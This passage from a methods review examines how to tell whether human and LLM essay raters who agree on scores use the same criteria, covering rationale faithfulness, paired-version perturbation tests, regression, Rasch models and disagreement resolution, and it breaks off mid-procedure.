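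A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the score. Nobody can simply read this off a model's output, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. A model answered a yes/no question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

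gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30 = 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its decision that an outside observer could not work out.

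The explanations could also be misleading. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after about 6% to 15% of the explanations. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation was that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so its reasonable-sounding principle did not explain both choices.

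When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often if the two people differed in education or occupation than if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features, and were not hiding a social bias. If the same is true of essay scoring, a model's rationale may be least reliable about the criteria that matter most.

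These results give some reason to collect rationales from LLM raters, but not to treat those rationales as records of how the model decided. The results come from yes/no predictions about short, structured descriptions. An essay has no fixed list of features, so a reader can predict much less from "the argument is underdeveloped" than from "the patient is over 60".

It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to alter an input so that their own prediction would change, and checked whether it did. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among commercial models. They suggest that size may help small models most, but the two tests also measure different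 abilities.

A single rationale can mislead because the model might give a different one next time. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation. A researcher could collect five rationales for each essay and record how often each reason appears. A reason that appears in all five is better evidence of how the model usually explains its scores, but it doesn't prove what determined the score.

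Irrelevant information can also alter a rationale. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small LLMs pairs of summaries with the same content and changed the labels identifying what kind of system had written each one. They report that the explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is hard to accept as it stands because, by their formula, a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, and explanations of the same two summaries would rarely have such opposed embeddings. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

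When the verdict had not changed, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations leaned towards the displayed label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's, but at most about 10% did for the other three models. The researchers also tried a procedure in which the model first writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scores the summaries using only those notes. When they padded one summary with redundant text, explanations shifted by 0.08 to 0.11 under this procedure and by 0.14 to 0.18 when the model gave a verdict directly. The shifts were largest, at 0.22 to 0.28, when they asked the model to consider the criteria without settling on the evidence first.

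Having the model write its evidence before it scores is a sensible precaution, because it cannot invent evidence to fit a score it has already given. But the model may still lean toward a score before it writes the notes, or the notes may have little effect on the score. The study also covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and reports no confidence intervals.

### Comparing thousands of reasons

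An LLM rater can write thousands of rationales in a day, far more than people can read. Tajik, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement as Data*, used cosine similarity to compare the reasoning of LLM coders across 9,746 pairs. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1-32B, with different assigned personalities, labelled what tutors and students said in online mathematics lessons. The researchers turned each copy's reasoning into an embedding and sorted the pairs as follows:

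| | Similar reasoning | Divergent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 4,598 (47%) | 2,193 (23%) |
| Different label | 275 (3%) | 2,680 (28%) |

The reasoning diverged for 32% of the matching labels. Reasoning similarity correlated only moderately with label agreement (0.54). It also varied more for labels on which human coders had agreed less in earlier work. For example, it varied less for greetings (human κ = 0.85) than for checks on a student's understanding (κ = 0.60).

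But the "divergent" reasoning behind matching labels still had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.97 for the "similar" reasoning. High values were likely because all the transcripts concerned the same codebook, and the 32% depends on where the researchers divided a narrow range. They also cut off transcripts longer than the embedding model's limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which could have removed the passage where the coder settled on a label. And because both coders were the same model, the results provide little evidence of how differently two separate models reason.

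Two people then reviewed 120 cases with matching labels and low similarity. Some differences were only in style or procedure. For example, one copy discussed every label in the codebook while the other went straight to the right one. Other differences concerned what a label covered, such as "Guiding feedback", which included confirming an answer, correcting one and explaining a step. Many of these examples seem to describe variety among the tutors' remarks rather than two explanations of the same remark. They are useful for dividing a broad label into narrower ones, but weaker evidence that the coders had different reasons for the same decision. The reviewed cases also had similarities of only 0.55 to 0.78, so they were not typical of the 2,193.

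In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures match expert judgment. Experts read three comments on the same classroom transcript or student essay and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the other two. They made 640 such choices for comments on students' mathematical reasoning and 458 for feedback on essays. The researchers then compared these choices with the predictions of 36 automatic measures, where a distance of 0 meant a perfect match.

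| | Mathematical reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all three comments | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada model) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1 choosing directly | 0.541 | 0.374 |

Embeddings appear almost useless here partly because of how the researchers converted similarities into probabilities. If three comments have pairwise similarities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the conversion gives them probabilities of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35. With these similarities, even an embedding model that always ranked the right comment first would reduce the distance only from 0.650 to 0.637. GPT-4.1 chose a comment directly, so it did not have this disadvantage.

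A separate test gives better evidence against using embeddings to compare reasons. Nam and colleagues rewrote two comments in a more formal style without changing their content. The similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while scores from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed by 5% or less. Two comments are a very small sample, but the result fits what Tajik and colleagues' reviewers saw. If one rater writes in full sentences and another in fragments, an embedding model may give their rationales a lower similarity score even when their reasons are the same. Reducing each rationale to short statements in a standard form before comparing them should help.

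GPT-4.1 did better, but not well enough to replace experts. On mathematical reasoning, it picked the same comment as most experts 71% of the time when experts found the choice easy and 44% when they found it difficult, compared with 33% for random guessing. Nam and colleagues recommend using LLMs to find cases for people to review. In a study of raters who gave the same score, the model could flag pairs of rationales that seem to differ, and people could read those and a random sample of the rest to catch any the model missed.

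Sometimes a researcher needs to know only whether a rationale is adequate, not whether it matches another rater's. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a yes/no form for this. When an LLM rater has chosen the better of two answers, an evaluator checks whether its rationale identifies a specific and substantive difference between them. "Answer A is more complete" fails unless the rationale explains what the other answer lacks. The form applies only to correct verdicts, so it can reveal raters who chose correctly without a good reason. But two raters can pass with entirely different reasons.

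Zhang and colleagues reconstruct human reasons instead of collecting them. They have a model score a work several times, giving its reasoning each time, and keep the first attempt whose score matches the human's as a stand-in for the human's thinking. Training other LLM raters on these reconstructions improved agreement with human scores, as did using them to write clearer guidelines. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a matching score makes similar reasoning more likely but does not guarantee it. In Henkel and colleagues' retells, at least 40% of matching scores came with a different explanation from the teacher's. Reconstructed reasons may therefore be useful for training, but they cannot show whether a human and a model reason alike, because the method assumes that matching scores indicate similar reasoning.

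## Testing which criteria drive the scores by changing the work

Paired-version tests can show which criteria affect a rater's scores without relying on the reasons the rater gives. A researcher changes one quality of an essay, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and compares the two versions' scores. If shuffling the paragraphs lowers one rater's scores but not another's, paragraph order matters more to the first rater.

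### Running the test

1. Choose a criterion on which the raters may differ, such as grammar, and decide in advance how large a change in score would matter.
2. Make an altered version of each essay that differs only in that quality. Also make a version with a harmless edit, such as a few synonyms, to see how much scores change for no good reason.
3. Ask people who will not be scoring the essays to check that each edit changed what it was meant to change and nothing else.
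4. Have every rater score all the versions without knowing which are altered. Human raters should see versions of the same essay weeks apart, mixed with other essays. An LLM rater should score each version several times, in a new conversation each time.
5. For each rater, subtract the original's score from the altered version's score, average the differences, and compare the averages between raters.

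Suppose two graders have a QWK of 0.85 on ordinary essays scored from 1 to 6. A researcher makes three altered versions of 40 of these essays and gets these average changes in score:

| Edit | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| A few synonyms | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Grammar errors added | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Paragraphs shuffled | −1.1 | −0.1 |

If the changes for individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of each average is 0.9/√40 = 0.14, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.3 points either way. Grammar clearly affects the second grader's scores, and paragraph order clearly affects the first's. The first grader may still give grammar some weight, because the true change could be as large as −0.4.

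Severity cannot explain this pattern. A grader who always scores half a point lower does so for both versions, so the half point cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wider use of the scale cannot explain it either, because the second grader's scores would then have fallen further than the first grader's after both edits.

However, a change in score does not show why the edit mattered. A grader who judges only the argument might also give a lower score if bad grammar makes the argument hard to follow, so the added errors should leave the meaning clear.

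### Did only one quality change?

Changing only one quality of a text is difficult. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that even a one-word edit can alter vocabulary, sentence structure and word statistics along with the intended quality, and that a language model may respond to any of these. The harmless edits give a baseline for such effects.

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) used a language model to make 104 damaged versions of 26 good answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. Each version was meant to be worse on one criterion. Two trained graders separately compared every version with its original, and both correctly named the damaged criterion all 104 times.

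But the graders knew which criterion had been targeted, so the check shows that they could recognise the intended damage but doesn't rule out other damage. One version with added spelling errors had also lost the capital letters at the start of some sentences. In another version, the model removed connecting phrases such as "First of all" but also replaced "in regards to" with "about", although the researchers describe the grammar and vocabulary as unchanged. A stricter check would have graders score both versions on every criterion without knowing which one was the target.

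### Essay-scoring models that ignore sentence order

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, were among the first to use paired versions to test whether essay-scoring models follow a rubric. They used essays by English learners from two collections, TOEFL11 and ELLIPSE, and made eight altered versions:

- one with the errors corrected
- three with added errors in spelling, subject–verb agreement or word order
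- two with more complex or simpler language
- two with the sentences shuffled, either within paragraphs or across the whole essay

GPT-4 Turbo corrected the essays and, separately, changed the complexity of their language. The researchers then measured features such as sentence length, vocabulary and error density. The corrections greatly reduced the errors but barely changed the complexity of the language.

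They compared LLMs that received only instructions with three smaller language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, that they had trained on human-scored essays. The table shows agreement with human scores on TOEFL11 and the average change in score, on a five-point scale, after three of the edits.

| | QWK with humans | Spelling errors added | Shuffled within paragraphs | Shuffled across the essay |
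|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | −0.92 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | −0.79 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| DeBERTa | 0.74 | −0.92 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.41 | −0.76 | −0.31 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.38 | −0.80 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.39 | −0.56 | −0.15 | −0.19 |

BERT agreed with the human raters far better than GPT-4 did, yet BERT's scores hardly changed when the sentences were shuffled. Students rarely write sentences in random order, so BERT could learn to predict human scores without using sentence order.

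Wang and colleagues conclude that LLMs follow scoring rubrics more fully than the smaller models do. The results support this for sentence order, with the partial exception of RoBERTa. But no human raters scored the altered essays, so we don't know how far the scores should have fallen. GPT-4's drop of 0.29 points seems small for an essay with randomly ordered sentences.

ELLIPSE matches the case of the two graders more closely, because two of the models had similar agreement with human scores. BERT had a QWK of 0.68, and a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on 100 scored essays had 0.63. Shuffling sentences within paragraphs lowered BERT's scores by 0.01 and the GPT-3.5 copy's by 0.18. The researchers say that further training preserved this sensitivity to sentence order, but shuffling raised the scores from the copy trained on 200 essays by 0.06.

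The test also detected that sentence order influenced GPT-4's scores, which its written feedback rarely showed. Three annotators tried to recognise each edit from the feedback alone. They recognised every edit that made the language more complex, but only 20% of those that shuffled sentences across the essay.

### Length, spelling and stock phrases

More recent LLM raters may be harder to influence with extra text. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that scores short answers about workplace and study situations from 1 to 5. Models from the GPT-5 family look for evidence of skills such as collaboration, and a regression turns their findings into a score. Writing quality is not supposed to count. The researchers altered 545 answers in several ways:

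| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added to name the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Situation restated, making answers 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| 10% of characters altered | 3.21 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 |
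| 50% of characters altered | 1.70 |
| Answer moved to another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score by 0.29. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, had found that repetition raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale in an earlier kind of scoring model.

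The stock sentence raised scores by 0.17, not much more than the 0.10 gain from altering one character in ten. Those alterations can hardly have improved the answers, so changes of about 0.1 are probably noise. It is more worrying that an answer to the wrong question about the same skill kept about 65% of the original's points above the minimum. The system therefore gives considerable credit for signs of a skill even when the answer does not address the situation.

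Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only one system, which they had designed to ignore writing quality. An LLM that gives one overall score might respond differently. Walsh and Ivan also cite earlier research in which spelling errors strongly affected human raters' scores, so lower agreement with human raters might be a strength of this system.

Mathew and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive small language errors when an essay's argument is well developed, but say that no existing data set can test this. A researcher could test it with paired versions by adding the same ten spelling errors to well-developed and thin essays, then comparing how many points human and LLM raters take off each kind.

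### Changing the model instead of the essay

Researchers can also change an open model's internal activity and measure the effect on its scores, as Huang and colleagues did with 25 models. For each criterion, they calculated the average difference in activity between original answers and versions made worse on that criterion. Adding the "grammar" difference while a model processes an answer with damaged grammar should raise the score. If the model treats grammar as a separate criterion, adding the "vocabulary" difference instead should raise the score much less.

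A difference in the work that matched the criterion being scored raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched difference did, which is about 2% of the matching difference's effect. The gap was similar, at 0.011 points, for the seven models that agreed best with human raters. The researchers conclude that the criteria do not affect these models' scores independently, so separate scores for grammar and vocabulary may not be separate judgments.

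Human raters can also let a general impression affect every criterion (a halo effect), and the models may have learned this from human writing about quality. The models were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions. Their median correlation with human scores was only 0.41. The results therefore provide little evidence about the large models that most people now use as raters.

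### Estimating weights from ordinary essays

Regression estimates a rater's criteria without altering any essays. A researcher measures features of each essay and finds the weights that best predict each rater's scores:

score = b₀ + b₁ × argument + b₂ × grammar + error

If b₁ is large for one rater and b₂ is large for another, the two raters seem to value different things. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* (2026) used 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students to compare human raters with Qwen, a Chinese LLM. The humans' and Qwen's overall scores were highly consistent, but Qwen's depended more on grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure. The human raters tolerated small errors and gave more weight to content and visual presentation.

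This method works poorly when the features are strongly correlated, as argument and language were in the first batch scored by Raters A and B. Suppose a regression on 100 essays explains 70% of the variance in a rater's scores, with both features standardised. The 95% confidence interval for each weight extends about 0.11 either way if the features are uncorrelated, and about 0.35 if they correlate at 0.95. In the second case, an estimated weight of 0.40 for argument would have an interval from 0.05 to 0.75. The interval is wider because few essays are strong on one quality and weak on the other, and only those essays can separate the two weights.

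More essays would narrow the interval, but they would not correct for a badly measured feature. A program can count grammar errors fairly accurately, but argument quality is much harder to measure. Suppose a rater judges only the argument, argument and grammar correlate at 0.8, and the researcher's measure of argument has a reliability of 0.5. Even with unlimited essays, the regression would give grammar a weight of 0.59 and argument only 0.37. Grammar gets a large weight because it helps predict the part of argument quality that the researcher's measure misses.

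The finding about Qwen could partly reflect this problem, since language is usually easier to measure than content. But all the raters scored the same essays, so measurement error alone would not easily explain why Qwen's weights differed from the humans'. Paired versions avoid both problems because the edit changes the grammar while the argument stays the same.

### What many-facet Rasch models can show

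Many-facet Rasch models estimate how severe each rater is, after allowing for the quality of the works that rater scored. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to human and LLM ratings of summaries. The model gives the odds that a rater will choose one score over the score just below it:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ_c is how hard it is to move from score c to the next. All four are measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds. If one rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4, a rater one logit more severe who is choosing between those two scores will give the 4 only 27% of the time.

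These models can reveal large differences that a correlation hides. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each LLM's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most and least severe LLMs differed by an average of 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

Severity also depended on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the LLMs' order of severity stayed nearly the same on the Portuguese essays (rank correlation of 0.89) but changed more on a set of English essays (0.56).

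A severity estimate does not identify a rater's criteria. Raters A and B would get the same severity in their first batch, because each passed 50 essays. The model assumes all raters are judging the same underlying quality, θ. Fit statistics measure how far a rater's scores depart from the model's predictions, so they can flag a rater who differs from the rest. But if nine raters mark the grammar and a tenth marks the argument, the tenth will look erratic even if the rubric is about argument. *Rating the Raters* (2026) advises treating poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, and a researcher then has to find out which is responsible.

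The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes versions that relax this assumption. These versions can show that one rater's scores follow the estimated quality less closely than another's, but the cause could be carelessness or a different criterion.

When raters score each criterion separately, the models can also show whether a rater is unusually strict about grammar or gives suspiciously similar scores on different criteria, which Eckes calls "illusory halo". In Sunkavalli's study, asking an LLM to score each criterion in a separate request halved the halo effect. But a rater can be strict about grammar without giving it a large weight in an overall score. To estimate that weight, a researcher can add altered essays to the analysis and test whether each rater becomes more severe when the grammar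 is worse.

### When correct writing and original ideas separate

Essays by LLMs can be a natural version of this test because they are often correct without being original. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed scores for six Korean student essays and 24 essays by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. Three students of Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

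The LLM essays averaged 71.8 points and the student essays 53.4. Spelling and appropriate register (a suitably formal style) accounted for 45% of the gap. All three readers gave every LLM essay the full 10 points for spelling, while the student essays averaged 5.3. The student essays scored higher for creative content, averaging 4.4 out of 10 compared with 1.4 for the LLM essays.

Park and Han report how closely the readers agreed on the total, on its three main parts and on three individual criteria, using intraclass correlations:

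| | One reader | Average of three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Organisation | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Expression | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Content | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Creative content | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Creative expression | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the last three rows all include zero. Similar totals can hide opposite judgments on a single criterion. For natural phrasing, which covers whether the Korean reads like a translation, one reader gave all six GPT-4o essays 0 out of 5 and another gave all six full marks. Their average totals for the same essays were 73.7 and 72.2.

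Part of the high agreement on the total comes from mixing two different groups of essays, as in Artstein's comparison with elephants and mice. All three readers gave the student essays lower average totals than any LLM's essays, but they did not rank the LLMs in the same order. The low figures for individual criteria also need some caution, because the researchers chose these three criteria after seeing the results, and because natural phrasing was officially scored as either 0 or 5, so a small difference in judgment could change the score by all five points.

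The readers' opinions about AI writing may also have affected their scores. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from LLMs, and while scoring they recorded whether they thought each essay was by a student or an LLM. A reader who suspected an LLM might have marked down the essay's phrasing for that reason. To test this, a researcher could rewrite only the phrases in the GPT-4o essays that sound translated, then give both versions to new readers who do not know that any of the essays came from an LLM.

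## Deciding what to do when scores agree and reasons differ

Suppose a researcher finds, from the graders' stated reasons or from paired versions of essays, that two graders with a high agreement coefficient use different criteria. The testing programme could retrain one of them, rewrite the rubric or do nothing. The right choice depends mainly on what people will do with the scores.

### When the difference can be left alone

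Differences in raters' criteria do little harm when people use the scores only to rank or select and the criteria usually lead to the same result. In the first batch of essays marked by Raters A and B, 92 of 100 students would get the same result from either rater. If a college uses the marks only to offer extra tutoring, and its new students write much like its old ones, it may not be worth retraining the raters to resolve eight doubtful cases in a hundred.

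Two raters can also have different but valid reasons for the same score. Lumley's rubric, for example, allowed a 1 for either an irrelevant text or an incomprehensible one.

Using different criteria can even make scores more valid when the construct covers several qualities. Suppose writing ability consists of argument and language in equal parts, the two correlate at 0.5, and raters make no errors. If two raters both judge only argument, they will agree perfectly, but the average of their scores will correlate with writing ability at only 0.87. If one judges argument and the other language, their scores will correlate at only 0.5, but the average will measure writing ability exactly. This works only if both raters score every essay, because otherwise an essay's score depends on which rater reads it.

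### When it needs attention

The case for acting on differences in raters' reasons is clearest when students will receive feedback. A student who fails because of a weak argument needs different advice from one who fails because of poor grammar, and matching scores don't show which advice is right.

A change in the students can also turn a harmless difference into a serious one, as it did in the second batch, where Raters A and B agreed no more often than by chance. Students can cause such a change by learning what a rater rewards. Suppose that, in the first batch, a grammar checker corrects the language in half of the essays where it was weak. Rater B, who judges only language, now passes 75 essays instead of 50. The share of those passes with a strong argument falls from 92% to 64%, and κ falls from 0.84 to 0.42.

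Reasons matter too when someone has to defend a decision. If a rubric covers only argument and a grader fails an essay for its grammar, the college will struggle to justify the mark on appeal, even if another grader would have failed the essay for its argument.

Wolfe's contrast between large-scale testing and local scoring is a good guide to whether to remove a difference in raters' reasoning or discuss it. In large-scale testing, a difference suggests that a rater has not fully adopted the rubric or is unsuited to the work, while in local scoring it can help staff decide what to teach next. Either kind of programme has to collect raters' reasons first, because matching scores don't show where the reasoning differs.

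### Changing the rubric, the scoring or the raters

Revising the rubric makes sense when its wording permits both readings. The revision takes little work and applies to every future rater, including an LLM that has the rubric in its prompt. However, raters may also disagree about the new wording, and scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

Scoring each criterion separately suits programmes that give feedback or want to control how much each quality counts. The programme sets the weights, so a grader can't let grammar decide the whole score. Separate scoring takes longer, and a grader's general impression can still influence the score for every criterion.

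Retraining is the better choice when the rubric is clear and one rater departs from it. The training should include examples, with explanations, in which the intended criterion and the irrelevant one would lead to different scores, since practice on ordinary essays would seldom expose the problem.

Some changes to the rating task raise agreement without resolving differences in what raters value. *Beyond Agreement: Rethinking Ground Truth in Educational AI Annotation* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes experiments by Henkel and Hills in which raters chose the better of two student responses instead of scoring each one. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80 for short answers about a text and from 0.70 to 0.78 for reading aloud. Accuracy on the short answers also improved by 13%, so the method probably did more than make raters consistent. But two raters can still prefer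 the same answer for different reasons.

### Keeping the difference in the data

Researchers can also keep more than one label for each item. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger cite Arhin and colleagues (2021), who relabelled three collections of possibly offensive messages in three ways. A strict label depended on whether the message contained offensive words, a relaxed label allowed for context, and a group label recorded how the message might seem if a member of the group it mentioned had written it. Agreement did not always improve, but the labels matched the output of existing toxicity classifiers more closely. This match is weak evidence of quality, since the classifiers may miss the same things as the annotators. A stronger reason to keep several labels is that researchers can later choose the one that suits their purpose.

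In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas and colleagues discuss a tutoring transcript in which two coders marked the student's errors. Both marked the two lines where the software reported a wrong answer, but each also marked two lines that the other did not. For the second error, one coder marked the student's wrong answer and the other marked the tutor's reply, "Not quite." Over the 11 lines shown, κ is only 0.21, although the coders seem to have noticed the same two errors. The paper's revised scheme records whether there is an error, whether the evidence is explicit (the software's message) or implicit (such as the tutor's reply), and whether the annotator is confident.

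Having graders mark how confident they are in each score adds almost no work and helps a programme find unclear items, but it will not reveal a grader who is confidently using the wrong criterion.

Programmes can also send unclear items to people. Thomas and colleagues describe a system in which one model checks another's labels and passes the doubtful ones to human annotators. The annotators should decide before they see the model's label, since a wrong label can mislead them. They should also receive a random sample of items on which the raters confidently agreed, because otherwise the programme will never examine cases in which raters gave the same score for different reasons.

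The remaining option is to accept the difference and report it. This is reasonable if the difference does not affect what the scores are used for and the published report states that use. Someone who later wants to use the scores for feedback will then know that they are unsuitable.

### How discussion can erase a difference

In many studies, researchers report that they discussed their disagreements until κ reached 0.80. Thomas and colleagues object that, unless the researchers explain how they settled these disagreements, this may amount to forcing consensus and deleting legitimate ambiguity from the data.

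Graders can reach a κ of 0.80 with little discussion. In the first example in this report, two graders agreed on 40 passes and 40 fails and disagreed on 20 essays, which gave κ = 0.60. If one grader adopts the other's grade on ten of the disputed essays, changing five passes to fails and five fails to passes, κ rises to 0.80. The graders may have learned nothing, and their κ could return to 0.60 on new essays.

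Suppose one of these graders judges argument, the other judges language, and neither makes mistakes. Then the 20 disputed essays are the ones on which the two criteria conflict, and they are the only evidence in the scores that the graders use different criteria. Changing those scores to match removes that evidence. The graders never discuss the other 80 essays because those scores already match.

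Discussion can also correct mistakes. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger praise a study by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts re-examined labels that LLMs had disputed, such as whether a text was factually consistent. The experts labelled the items independently and then discussed their disagreements, which raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.486 to 0.851. Factual consistency can often be checked against a source, so discussion is more likely to uncover errors than to suppress a legitimate view. Nahum and colleagues also reported both values, but the 0.851 was measured after discussion, so it is poor evidence that two other experts would agree as closely.

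Researchers who settle scores by discussion should keep the original scores and reasons, report κ for those original scores, and measure agreement again on new items that the raters score independently.

### Four changes in practice

Thomas and colleagues propose four changes for research on AI in education:

1. Use agreement to locate problems with definitions or raters, instead of treating a value such as 0.80 as a pass mark.
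2. Report who the raters were, how the codebook developed, how the researchers divided the material into units and how they settled disagreements.
3. Check LLM raters for bias, and test whether people can predict an LLM's judgment from its explanation.
4. Add evidence that the labels are valid and that systems trained on them help students.

To support the second change, they cite a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5% of the articles lacked any reliability measure or coding protocol. They also want experienced teachers to help define what is measured, as co-authors and not only as annotators.

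For the first change, they collected values of κ that researchers had reportedly accepted:

| Task | κ |
|---|---|
| Certifying people to observe students' behaviour and emotions | 0.60 |
| Two people scoring open answers in online lessons for tutors | 0.55–0.93 |
| Experts and LLMs labelling what tutors do in a conversation | 0.38–0.58 |

Past recommendations for minimum agreement ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. Thomas and colleagues argue that researchers should expect less agreement when a task requires more interpretation. For example, deciding whether a tutor used a student's name is easier than deciding whether a ten-second silence means thought or distraction. This is a good reason to reject a universal cut-off, but the table is weak support for lower cut-offs. The range for LLMs seems to describe how the models performed rather than how well they should perform, since they struggled with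 tutoring moves that depended on social context.

Thomas and colleagues also suggest that when κ is low, the cases raters do agree on can still be useful. If raters with different backgrounds agree on a difficult case, they argue, it is probably an unusually clear example. That may often be true, but the raters could have agreed for different reasons. A researcher who wants to use such cases to train teachers should first ask the raters to explain their ratings.

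### Checking scores against outcomes

Checking how well each rater's scores predict another measure avoids treating human scores as the standard. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger describe a study in which 88 people training as tutors answered open and multiple-choice questions on the same skills. Multiple-choice results correlated at 0.421 with human scores for the open answers, 0.406 with GPT-4o's scores and 0.477 with scores from LearnLM, another LLM. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with human scores runs from about 0.23 to 0.58, so the study does not show that any rater was better than the others.

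Similar correlations would not show that the raters used the same criteria either. Thomas and colleagues point out that a label of "confusion" might predict poor results even if the students were really frustrated, because the two states often occur together. They recommend checking whether each label predicts its own distinct outcome. Raters A and B could be compared on an outcome that depends much more on argument than on language, such as performance in an oral debate. Later essay grades would be less useful because they would probably be related to both raters' scores.

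A stricter check is whether a system built on the labels improves learning. Both papers cite Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that advises tutors during lessons. Tutors with access to it used more of the strategies associated with good teaching, such as guiding questions, and their students mastered more material. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger note that the study did not relate particular strategies to learning gains. The results therefore support the system as a whole more than they support any single label.

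### When qualitative researchers should report agreement

In some research, raters' different readings are part of the result, and a coefficient may be the wrong thing to report. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, examined 251 qualitative papers from two conferences on how people use computers. Of these, 139 described some way of reaching agreement, but only 32 reported an agreement measure. Seventeen of the 32 used Cohen's kappa, and six gave only a percentage.

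McDonald and colleagues advise against requiring agreement in several situations:

- The codes are a step towards developing themes or a theory.
- One researcher has knowledge from long fieldwork that a second coder would lack.
- The participants interpret their own data.
- The research aims to bring out marginal views that a consensus could suppress.
- The coding needs almost no interpretation.

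They recommend calculating a coefficient when coders divide the data between them, apply codes fixed in advance, or report how often something occurs. They followed this advice themselves. Two of them calculated κ = 0.849 on 70 papers before dividing up the work of choosing which papers to include. They did not calculate κ for simpler coding, such as whether a paper reported a coefficient.

Most of this advice is sensible, but McDonald and colleagues also write that binary coding probably needs only one coder. That holds for checking whether a paper mentions kappa, but not for deciding whether an essay passes, which is also binary but takes a great deal of judgment.

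They note that coders who agree on a code may still interpret it differently, and that this difference may be valuable. They therefore suggest describing the data that caused disagreement as well as the procedure for resolving it. Researchers who use a coefficient could register a target value in advance and justify it.

McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, analysed 919 publications that cite these guidelines and found that interpretive aims often appear alongside expectations about coding and agreement. They want researchers to explain how they reached an interpretation instead of relying on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices".

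*A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis* (Chen, Lotsos and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative to agreement for open coding, in which coders invent their own codes. Its method merges the codes from all human and AI coders and measures how much of the combined set each coder covers, how much each overlaps with the others, how many new ideas each adds, and how far each one's emphasis diverges. A person still has to read the new ideas, because a model told to produce too many codes also scored higher on novelty.

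### Replacing a human rater with an LLM

A programme that wants to replace people with an LLM needs to know whether the model agrees with them as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose this procedure:

1. At least three people and the LLM label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
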